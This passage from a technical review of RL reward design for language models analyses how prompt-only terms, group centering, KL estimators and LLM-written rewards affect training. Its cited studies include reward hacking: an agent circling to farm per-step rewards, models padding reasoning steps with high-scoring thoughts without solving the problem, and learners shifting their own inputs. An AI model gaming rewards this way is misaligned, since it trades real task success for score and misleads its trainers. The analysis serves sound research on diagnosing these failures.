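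*MICA* combines both horizons. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 84.2 on a test of empathy in long conversations, against 73.6 for GRPO. REINFORCE++ scored 74.2 with one reward per conversation and 78.3 with the per-turn changes, so the denser reward accounts for only part of the gain. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) explains that one-step differences show more clearly which reply deserves credit but can miss delayed effects, while long-horizon returns capture those effects but mix in the influence of later replies.

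A reply can also change what the user will reward later, and then averages can be misleading. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess player who takes white or black on a coin toss and is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the player can choose to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at one half, but the player benefits from the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By contrast, the mood rating only adds to the reward, so it affects the expected gradient only through its average after each reply.

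### Selection between learners

Even if each action is credited only with the reward from its own turn, a policy can still come to influence later rewards if something outside the update rule selects for that influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a game that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
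|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

If the learner cooperated on its last move, its current reward is 1 higher whichever move it makes now, so this term is fixed by the time it acts. Cooperating now lowers the current reward by 0.5 but raises the next one by 1. A REINFORCE learner that counted only the current reward learned to defect, as expected from the zero-average-score identity.

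Many learners began to cooperate when population-based training was added. This method runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners' own update rule still ignored the future, but cooperators had higher rewards because they had cooperated before, so the selection step copied them. Larger populations and more frequent selection increased the effect.

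Q-learning with no credit for future rewards also kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It estimated one value per move without seeing the previous move. While it mostly cooperated, it rarely tried defecting, so its estimate for defection rose slowly. Once it switched to defecting, it was soon defecting after defections, and the estimate fell again.

A similar effect appeared in a simulated news recommender, where showing a topic increases users' interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Rotating learners between copies of the environment largely removed the problem in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

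A similar selection happens when a developer trains several chatbots on live conversations and keeps the one with the highest average reward. If all the chatbots answer the same fixed pool of prompts, c(x) adds the same amount to each average and can't affect the choice. But if each chatbot's replies shape its later prompts, the choice can favour a chatbot whose replies lead to prompts with a high c(x). Such shifts in the prompts can also make a reward curve misleading.

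### A constant for every token

The policy influences a bonus of 0.01 per token through the length of its answer, though the bonus looks even more fixed than a mood rating because it is the same for every token and every prompt. It adds 1 to the reward of a 100-token answer and 3 to that of a 300-token answer. If a correct answer gets 1 before the bonus, a wrong answer of 300 tokens gets a total of 3, more than the 2 for a correct answer of 100 tokens. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the difference of 2 in the bonus multiplies the optimal odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by exp(2), or about 7.4.

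The bonus's effect also depends on the credit horizon. If each token received credit only for its own reward, the bonus would be the same for every possible next token and would teach the policy nothing. With credit for later rewards, a token that continues the answer also gets credit for the bonuses that follow, while the end-of-text token doesn't. Discounting weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.99, the two bonuses are worth 0.63 and 0.95 at the start of the answer, a difference of 0.32.

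Group centering can't remove the bonus because length varies within a group. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can amplify even a tiny bonus, as it does with format rewards.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's moves from the learner's, and the learner gets more reward for moves classified as the expert's. Let D be the discriminator's estimated probability that a move is the expert's. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. The reward is zero after an episode ends, so the first encourages the learner to keep going and the second encourages it to stop early.

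In the three-state example, the expert takes one step to the middle state and another to the goal. A learner can instead step back once from the middle state and repeat the first move before going to the goal. With an ideal discriminator and γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the learner gets more reward from the detour than from copying the expert.

They also replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always returned 0.5, making the reward a constant 0.69 per step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score. The reward contained no information about the expert, so that score came entirely from the incentive to stay upright.

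Their remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. This works for a constant reward c because a reward of c at every step forever adds up to c/(1 − γ), no matter when the episode ends. For a language model with a length limit, the equivalent would be to give 0.01 for every unused token too. With no discount, every answer would then get the same total bonus, so the bonus would cancel.

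Rewards that can be either positive or negative may still bias how long episodes last. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that such rewards start out mostly negative, because an untrained learner is easy to distinguish from an expert, so learners often end their episodes early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that these rewards are unbiased and can overcome the tendencies both to prolong episodes and to end them early. The effect depends on how the average reward for continuing compares with the reward for stopping, and that average can change during training.

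The same issue arises when a process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models can raise their total score by repeating unnecessary steps. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that summing the scores taught models to write high-scoring preparatory thoughts without ever solving the problem. The researchers avoid this by using the lowest step score instead.

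Subtracting a baseline can create the opposite bias. If a trainer subtracts b from each step's reward before summing, the total reward for an answer with n steps falls by nb, so a positive b favours answers with fewer steps. Cheng and colleagues observed that answers collapsed to one step with a step-level baseline, and they use a token-level baseline instead.

### One network that writes problems and solves them

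In self-play, a proposer writes problems for a solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common proposer reward, 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. A problem's difficulty results from the proposer's action, but it is already fixed when the solver answers, so a difficulty bonus given for every answer is a prompt-only term for the solver.

In GRPO, a reward term affects the update only if it varies within a group. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a system that rewards the proposer for difficulty and the solver for correctness and updates both with GRPO. A difficulty bonus would cancel in a group of answers to one problem, because every answer would get the same bonus. But difficulty varies among problems written from one proposer prompt, so the reward doesn't cancel when the group mean is subtracted, and it teaches the proposer which problems to write.

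*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to both propose and solve problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs them to check the problem and find the output. The model then attempts a task such as predicting that output. A correct answer earns 1. Proposing the problem earns 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The following calculation leaves out the penalties for bad formatting and wrong answers.

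Writing problems and answering them both update the same parameters. However, the difficulty reward multiplies only the score (the gradient of the log-probability) of the problem's text, and the correctness reward multiplies only the score of the answer. The model therefore gets no direct credit for failing at its own problems.

This separation matters because the paper's stated objective adds the proposer's reward to λ times the solver's and maximizes the sum over the shared parameters. If an answer is correct with probability p and the solver makes n attempts, the expected sum is

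(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n + λp.

At λ = 1 this equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. At p = 0.5 and n = 8, its slope in p is only 0.06, compared with 1 for the correctness reward alone. At λ = 0.5 the slope is −0.44, so following the full gradient would teach the solver to fail more often. The algorithm avoids this by treating the proposer's reward as a fixed number and crediting it only to the problem's text.

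*Absolute Zero* also computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each of its three task types in each role. This removes any reward offset between problems and answers. Problems of the same type still differ in difficulty, though, and those differences add noise to the solver's advantages, as they do with a batch mean.

The difficulty reward can still change the answers indirectly, because an update that makes the model write different problems also changes the parameters it uses to solve them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) presents this transfer as an advantage, since learning to write valid problems should help the model solve them. In *Absolute Zero*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 without any human-written training problems. That gain comes from the whole system,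 so we can't tell from it how much the difficulty reward contributed.

The reward for a given problem also changes as the solver improves. In a toy model from *DARC* (2026), the solver's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(difficulty − ability)), and the proposer's reward is highest, at 0, when that chance is one half. For a problem of difficulty 0, the reward falls from 0 to −0.38 as the solver's ability rises from 0 to 2. The proposer therefore has to keep changing its problems, and *DARC* argues that this coupling between the proposer's reward and the solver's ability makes training inherently unstable.

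Measured difficulty can affect the solver directly if a trainer adds it to the solver's own reward. Suppose every answer in a group of G gets a bonus of w(1 − s), where s is the share of correct answers. Group centering cancels the bonus exactly, but a batch-wide baseline does not. Each correct answer then lowers its own bonus by w/G, which shrinks the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − w/G. In a group of four, w = 2 halves the incentive to be correct, and w > 4 makes wrong answers more rewarding on average than correct ones.

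## What do audits of published reward designs find?

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the reward functions in 19 papers on training self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in depth, usually writing to the authors for missing details. They also developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

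### Eight checks on rewards for driving

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits that often go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of rewarding only good outcomes. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in depth, including eight of these thirteen. None of the eight separated these shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the terms preserved the optimal policy.

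For nine of the ten papers, the reviewers could compare the total reward of two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. The reviewers also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more. Even under the strictest reward function, driving still earned more for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

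The research groups behind eight of the ten papers explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had tuned them by trial and error. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

These flaws mostly involve terms that do change behavior. To see whether the checks would also catch a term that ignores the policy's action, suppose a driving reward adds 5 for every trip that starts in snow, however the trip goes.

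| Check | Would it catch the snow bonus? |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Partly: a reviewer would notice that the bonus measures no outcome, but would then pass it as safe |
| Preference between trips | No, if both trips start in the same weather |
| Acceptable risk | No, if all the trips start in the same weather |
| Loopholes in learned behavior | No, because the bonus rewards no particular behavior |
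| Missing attributes | No, and the bonus may make the reward look as if it covers winter driving |
| Redundant attributes | No, because the bonus doesn't measure an outcome that another term already covers |
| Trial-and-error design | Only indirectly, if someone asks why the bonus has the size it has |
| Incomplete description | Only indirectly, because the check doesn't require a description of the baseline or normalization |

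*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows why the snow bonus doesn't affect the risk check. A successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p is 5/6. The snow bonus adds 5 to every outcome, so the equation becomes 15p − 45(1 − p) = 5, and p is still 5/6.

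Comparing trips with different starts can instead produce a false alarm. In the two-prompt batch, a correct answer to prompt A earns 1, while a wrong answer to prompt B earns 2 because of the difficulty bonus. A reviewer who prefers the correct answer would report a mismatch, but the policy never chooses between a response to A and a response to B. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks that never end, potential-based shaping preserves every preference between two distributions of trips only if both have the same distribution of starting states.

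"Towards Improving Reward Design in RL: A Reward Alignment Metric for RL Practitioners" introduces a score, based on rank correlation, for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The score is designed to ignore potential-based shaping, so that rewards that differ only in their shaping terms score the same. In a study of 11 practitioners, access to the score increased the rate of choosing reward functions that trained good policies by 41%. However, designers can't use the score to detect whether a reward contains a shaping term of this kind.

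Knox and colleagues meant their checks to work with any learning algorithm. The checks therefore leave out the algorithm, which matters most for a prompt-only term because it determines whether the term cancels, adds noise or changes the policy.

### Bonuses that a group shares

Group centering can also remove terms that the policy does influence. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group. Designers use such rewards to keep a model's answers varied or match them to the range of opinions in a population.

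Suppose GRPO samples two responses, and each earns f for its quality plus λd, where d measures how much the two responses differ and λ is the weight of this bonus. Both responses get the same bonus, because the first differs from the second exactly as much as the second differs from the first. The rewards are f₁ + λd and f₂ + λd, and their mean is (f₁ + f₂)/2 + λd. The first response's advantage is therefore

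A₁ = f₁ + λd − (f₁ + f₂)/2 − λd = (f₁ − f₂)/2.

The bonus cancels for any λ, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore it. But unlike a difficulty bonus, it should have influenced training, because a policy that varies its answers earns more of it. The usual argument that a baseline is harmless doesn't apply, because the baseline includes the other response's reward, which depends on the response being scored.

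In larger groups, part of the bonus survives. A response that stands out raises its own bonus, and it raises the other responses' bonuses by the same total amount. The true gradient of the group's average reward counts both effects, which gives the bonus a weight of 2. GRPO counts the first effect but subtracts 1/(K − 1) of the second, where K is the group size. The bonus therefore keeps

(1 − 1/(K − 1)) / 2 = (K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

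of its proper weight. That is 0 in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. A designer can compensate by multiplying λ by 3 in groups of four or by 7/3 in groups of eight, but no λ works in groups of two.

Gao and colleagues tested the theory by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Each answer's reward was twice the share of that country's respondents who chose it, minus the share of the other responses in the group that matched it. The best policy under this reward gives each answer as often as the country's respondents did.

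In groups of two, both responses receive the same penalty for giving the same answer, so the penalty cancels. That leaves a reward for choosing the most popular answer.

| Policy | Squared error against human answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.20 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 0.49 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 0.18 |
| REINFORCE, no group baseline | 0.13 |
| Corrected method, groups of two | 0.08 |

GRPO with groups of two more than doubled the error. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Gao and colleagues had predicted this collapse before running the experiment. Over 13 configurations, their formulas also predicted how concentrated the trained policies would become, with a correlation of 0.995. This makes it very likely that the baseline caused the failure. The corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group's average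 reward.

The audit classifies about a dozen published reward designs. A reward that credits every response whenever any response in the group is correct disappears completely under GRPO. A penalty for repeating other responses keeps 15/31 of its weight in groups of 32. With this penalty, the response being scored affects the other responses' rewards, and therefore the baseline, even though the policy's parameters don't appear in the reward formula. The paper that introduced the penalty had argued that their absence made GRPO's estimate unbiased.

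A weakened bonus can still be useful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each response's quality by its average difference from the rest of the group. Trained this way with groups of eight and group centering, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, compared with 5.28 before training and 2.08 after GRPO training on quality alone.

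On the same benchmark, Gao and colleagues trained their Qwen model with a similar reward, also in groups of eight, and the number of distinct answers fell from 4.33 to 3.51. The two studies used different models and different measures of how much responses differ. Li and colleagues used a classifier that judges whether two responses mean the same thing, while Gao and colleagues used a graded distance. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because Gao and colleagues calculate that, for small sets of answers, GRPO with groups of eight achieves 93% of the corrected method's objective with a yes-or-no measure but only 70% with a graded one.

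### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

A penalty can also have no effect on average because of how the code differentiates it. Some trainers estimate the KL penalty from the sampled responses, add the estimate to the loss and let the software compute the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even when the estimate is correct on average.

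The simplest estimate is log(π/π_ref) for each sampled response. Its average is exactly the KL. But π_ref doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so the gradient of the estimate is just the score, and

E[ ∇log(π/π_ref) ] = E[ ∇log π ] = 0.

The reference policy does not appear in the gradient, so the penalty can't pull the policy towards it. With a KL weight of β, the penalty has the same effect as adding −β to every response's reward without subtracting a baseline. Group centering can't remove this constant, because the trainer adds the penalty to the loss after computing the advantages.

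The software treats the sampled responses as fixed, although changing the policy also changes which responses the policy samples. The correct gradient of the KL is the average of log(π/π_ref)·∇log π. Trainers can get it by differentiating half the squared log ratio, ½(log(π/π_ref))², even though that is a biased estimate of the KL.

A third estimate, log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1, is popular because it is less noisy. Differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. In the one-logit example, suppose the reference policy gives the good response probability 0.7 and training has raised this to 0.8. The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to the logit. A positive gradient means minimizing the loss lowers the probability, back towards 0.7.

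| Term in the loss | After a good response | After a bad response | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | +0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| log(π/π_ref) + π_ref/π − 1 | +0.025 | +0.400 | +0.100 |
| ½(log(π/π_ref))² | +0.027 | +0.324 | +0.086 |

The low-noise version does pull the policy back, but it leads to a different optimum once training also includes a reward. The difference is small when the KL weight β is large. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the optimal probability of the good response is 0.84, compared with 0.86 under the intended penalty. With β = 0.1, the bad response keeps a probability of 2.8% instead of about 0.002%.

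Tang and Munos compared the estimates when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The version with zero expected gradient reached the same reward only at a larger KL, whatever the value of β. The low-noise version did about as well as the correct one, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two policies were much further apart, and the low-noise version did little to reduce the intended KL.

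They describe a second common error, in which trainers compute a separate KL loss for each token. This leaves out a token's effect on the penalties of later tokens, even if each token's own gradient is correct. The same credit-horizon problem arises with user moods and per-token bonuses. In the imitation experiment, including the later penalties made the KL fall faster.

Tang and Munos list the TRL and Open Instruct libraries and the published GRPO pseudocode among the implementations that these errors may affect. Reusing old responses without importance weights makes the first error worse, because the penalty then pushes the current policy away from the older policy that generated them, as a negative constant reward does.

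### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can also write reward functions as code, in which case perhaps nobody has thought through each term. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for agents trained with PPO, mostly in small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, one of these grid worlds, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded 2.3% of the time without extra rewards and an average of 58.3% of the time with a reward function written in one attempt, but some functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

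A qualitative review of these functions found two recurring problems. The first is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. As with the bonus of 0.01 per token, the agent controls how many times it collects the reward.

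The second problem was misunderstanding the environment's code, for example using the wrong numbers for actions or reading undocumented fields. Such a mistake can turn a useful bonus into a constant. If the reward function adds a bonus when a field changes, but the environment never sets that field, the bonus is the same in every episode, usually zero.

Wang and colleagues also built automatic warnings to help the language model revise its reward function. The first warns of possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The second warns that the rewards may be too weak if the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1. A constant bonus of 0.6 per episode could trigger the first warning without causing any bad behavior, and could prevent the second when the other rewards are too weak.

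A similar false alarm occurred in their experiments with simulated running robots. These tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward was about 2,000. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared every time, and the language model kept removing useful parts of its reward function.

On the grid worlds, revision raised success to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8, and from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor, another task with a key, but the revised functions also benefited from a prompt that listed common mistakes. With that list and the raw results, but without the specific warnings, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. With only the raw results, it was 68.6% and 11.5%. In a later comparison, the first attempt got the same list and a complete description of the environment. Revision then made no statistically reliable difference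 for any of three language models on two tasks, and no function used undocumented fields or invalid actions. Explaining the environment and the common mistakes at the start may therefore be enough to prevent many of these errors.

### Checking formulas term by term

Several recent papers on training language models include terms or weights that depend only on the prompt. None of them set out to look for such terms, and there may be no systematic survey of them. This section classifies the terms by applying the algebra of centering and normalization to the published formulas, and the classifications are the papers' own only where the text says so. A term is inert if it has no effect on the advantages, rescaling if it only changes how much a prompt counts, and active if it changes the advantages of responses relative to each other.

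The closest match to a difficulty bonus is in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains with GRPO and scores answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. One of its rewards includes "an explicit bonus for prompts with larger rubric sets". Because the number of criteria is fixed before the model answers, the bonus is inert under ordinary GRPO, whether it is added to the finished score or multiplied by it. It could be active only if a nonlinear step followed it, such as the power transform that the paper uses to emphasize high scores. The penalty for harmful content is active because it depends on the answer.

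*Mental-R1* (2026), which trains models to assess mental health from text, has a prompt-dependent weight instead of a bonus. Its reward is

r(o, d, y) = r_f(o) + η_{d,y}·r_a(o, y),

where o is the response, d the dataset and y the correct label. The format reward r_f is +α or −α, and the answer reward r_a is +1 or −1. The weight η is meant to make correctness count for more on rare labels and small datasets.

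Whether η matters depends on the format rewards. Suppose α = 1 and a group contains all four combinations: right answer and right format, right answer and wrong format, wrong answer and right format, and wrong answer and wrong format.

| Answer and format | GRPO advantage, η = 0.5 | GRPO advantage, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| Right answer, wrong format | −0.45 | +0.45 |
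| Wrong answer, right format | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The weight matters in this group because it determines whether a right answer makes up for a wrong format. η cancels once every response has the right format, as *Mental-R1* states. The extra emphasis on rare labels therefore applies only early in training, while the model is still learning the format.

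*Physical Plausibility Reasoning via HCM-GRPO* (2025) uses a similar weight for questions with several right answers. If R is the set of answers the model selects and A(q) is the correct set, the reward is

r = |R ∩ A(q)| / |A(q)| · 1[R ⊆ A(q)].

The last factor is 1 if every selected answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The denominator, |A(q)|, is the same for every response to a question, so ordinary GRPO cancels it if this is the only reward, even though the paper describes the formula as "difficulty-normalized". Suppose a question has four right answers. Three responses find one, two and four of them, and a fourth includes a wrong answer. Rewards of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 0. The useful part of the formula is the numerator, which gives partial credit.

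The same paper has a second way to emphasize difficult questions, which does work. It multiplies the whole GRPO objective for a question by 1 + γ if an earlier version of the model got the question wrong. With γ = 1, those questions count twice as much as the others. The multiplication happens after the advantages are normalized, so normalization doesn't cancel it.

*GUI-C²* (2026), which trains models to find the screen element that an instruction refers to, also puts its weight outside the advantage. It gives each example a difficulty q between 0 and 1 and multiplies its loss by

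α = clip(1 + λ_d(q − 0.5)),

where λ_d sets the strength of the effect and the clipping keeps α within chosen limits. If λ_d = 1 and the limits are wide enough, the hardest examples get a weight of 1.5 and the easiest 0.5. This is rescaling. The paper subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so multiplying the rewards by α would have worked too.

*ExpThink* (2026), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, is based on this kind of cancellation. It states that under GRPO a difficulty signal in the reward is "silently cancelled before reaching the gradient". It attributes this to the standard deviation being about the same for very hard prompts as for very easy ones. That similarity explains why GRPO gives those prompts similar weight, but the signal would cancel even if their standard deviations differed.

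The method divides the centered rewards by the number of correct responses instead of the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick's formula for a prompt's total push then gives a weight proportional to the share of wrong responses. A prompt with one correct response in eight therefore gets seven times the weight of one with seven correct, while GRPO weights them equally. A difficulty weight that multiplies the reward would also keep its effect under this method, because it doesn't change the number of correct responses.

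Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, avoid scores with an arbitrary level by ranking the responses in each group. For tasks without a reliable answer key, the reward is

s_i = (r_max − r_i) / (r_max − 1),

where r_i is the response's rank, 1 is the best rank and r_max is the worst. The constant part, r_max/(r_max − 1), is inert, because every response in the group gets it. Dividing by r_max − 1 is inert as well if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation. Only the ranks are active. In a group of four without ties, the rewards are always 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the average reward stays at 0.5 however much the policy improves. With a difficulty bonus, the reward can rise without any improvement in the policy, and here the policy can improve without any rise in the reward.

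For tasks with an answer key, Niu and colleagues add a small bonus for rank to the correctness score:

s_i = s_i^rule + τ·tanh(r_max/r_i − 1).

When every response in a group is wrong, only the bonus varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its scale, τ, just as it cancels the weight of a small format reward. In a group of four, the best-ranked wrong response gets an advantage of +1.23 whether τ is 0.5 or 0.001. Without the division, the advantage would be proportional to τ. To limit the effect of the division, Niu and colleagues cap the advantages of wrong responses.

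The next table compares the effect of these terms under two kinds of group normalization.

| Term or weight | Mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | Mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-size bonus added to the score | Inert | Inert |
| Rubric-size bonus multiplying the score | Inert | Rescaling |
| Weight on correctness, format varies | Active | Active |
| Weight on correctness, format constant | Inert | Rescaling |
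| Division by the number of right answers | Inert | Rescaling |
| Difficulty weight on the loss | Rescaling | Rescaling |
| Size of the rank bonus, all responses wrong | Inert | Rescaling |

### Thresholds in constrained training

A threshold is a constant that can be inert in one part of an algorithm and essential in another. Suppose a designer wants the highest reward for which the average toxicity score, or cost, stays at or below a limit d. A standard approach is to train on

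r − ν·(cost − d) = r − ν·cost + ν·d,

where ν is a multiplier that the trainer adjusts during training. With d = 0.1 and ν = 2, the last term adds 0.2 to the reward of every response. It is a prompt-only term, and group centering removes it. PPO's critic has to learn it, and has to learn it again whenever ν changes. If ν rises to 5, for example, the offset grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

The threshold d still affects the policy through the multiplier ν. The trainer raises ν when the average cost is above d and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below d. If the average cost is 0.3, a threshold of 0.1 makes the penalty stronger, while a threshold of 0.4 makes it weaker. A programmer can delete ν·d from the reward under GRPO, but deleting d from the rule that updates ν would remove the cost limit.

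The threshold also affects the reward if the trainer penalizes only the part of each response's cost above it, using max(0, cost − d). With d = 0.1, two responses with costs of 0.05 and 0.3 have penalties of 0 and 0.2 before multiplying by ν. The gap between them is 0.2 instead of 0.25, and moving the threshold changes it. This penalty also gives no reward for lowering the toxicity of a response already below the threshold, whereas the first formula rewards every reduction as long as ν is positive.

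## How can one test whether a reward term shapes behavior?

A published formula shows what a reward term should do, but a working trainer may also contain caps, filters and normalization options that the formula leaves out. The table lists six tests for checking what a term does in a real system, from least to most resource-intensive.

| Test | What it requires | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read the formula | The reward code | Overlooking where the code uses the term |
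| Split the variance | Logged values of each term | Trusting a log that is too short or too recent |
| Recompute the advantages | The same logs and the trainer's normalization code | Leaving the term in the critic |
| Shift the reward | One saved batch and a few updates | Taking rounding errors for an effect |
| Compare gradients | Many batches | Taking noise for a steady push |
| Retrain without the term | Several full runs of each version | Taking too few runs as proof of no effect |

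### A rising average

People often skip these tests and look at a dashboard that plots each term's average during training. A rising average doesn't show that the policy has learned to earn the term, because a change in the mix of prompts can also raise it. Suppose every response to a B-type prompt gets the difficulty bonus of 2. The average bonus then rises as B-type prompts become more common, even if the policy still solves 75% of prompts like A and 25% of prompts like B.

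| Share of B-type prompts | Average bonus | Average correctness | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |

The policy is the same in all three rows, so if a trainer gradually moves to harder problems, the total reward can rise by two thirds while accuracy falls and the policy learns nothing.

A term's average can also rise because the policy improves on another term. Suppose the support chatbot's reward includes the user's mood before each reply, and the trainer credits each reply only with its own turn's reward. The mood term then has no expected effect on the policy. If users send an angry message after 20% of correct replies and 60% of wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% reduces the share of angry messages from 40% to 28%. The average mood term rises from −0.40 to −0.28 entirely because of the correctness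 reward.

Plotting the terms on a fixed set of prompts removes the effect of changes in the prompt mix, but not the effect of progress on other terms. A steady average reward is no more informative, since it can hide opposing changes in its terms. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose reward held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had improved on terms that were easier to improve, such as the cost of its searches, which offset the lost accuracy.

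### Reading the formula

One can check whether a reward term depends on the response by tracing each input in its formula to its source. A difficulty rating stored with the prompt can't depend on it, but a word count or a test result can. The next step is to find every place where the code uses the term, because a number that is constant within a group can still control something else.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on mathematics problems in two stages. In the first, the model answers each problem eight times. If fewer than half the answers are correct, the trainer replaces the problem with a version broken into sub-questions and gives partial credit for them. The comparison with one half determines which prompt and which reward the model trains on, even though it looks like a prompt-only quantity because its result is the same for all eight answers.

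A learned reward model has no formula that is useful to read. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined such networks by computing how sensitive the reward is to each input, blurring parts of an image, and feeding in handmade inputs. In one grid world, the agent should get a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The sensitivity maps suggested that the network's output depended only on the image after the move. The researchers guessed that it depended on whether a goal was still visible. When they erased the goal from the image, the network gave a reward close to 1, even though the agent had not reached the goal.

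That serious flaw didn't necessarily spoil the policy. In a second environment with two goals, the network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else. Policies trained on these distorted rewards earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct ones. Michaud and colleagues conclude that sensitivity in the reward doesn't predict an effect on the policy, and mention potential-based shaping as a known case where there is no effect.

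A useful test of a language model's reward model is to reword the prompt and keep the responses the same. If this raises every response's score by 3, the reward model is sensitive to the prompt's wording, but the score differences between responses, which train the policy, haven't changed.

### Splitting the variance

The next test needs a log of each term's value for each response, labelled by prompt. Verma recommends keeping such a log anyway, together with the version of the reward code, so that one can put new questions to old runs. A term's total variance splits exactly into two parts:

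total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages.

The table does this for the two-prompt batch, with an added format reward of 0.1 that one response to B fails to earn.

| Term | Values for A | Values for B | Within groups | Between prompts | Share within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 75% |
| Difficulty bonus | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
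| Format | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 86% |

The bonus has four times the total variance of correctness, but all of that variance is between groups, so group centering removes the bonus. The format reward is tiny but can affect the policy, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify it when little else varies. Bin Javaid and colleagues used the same kind of variance split to find that most of the variation in AMORTIX's rewards came from the scaffolds.

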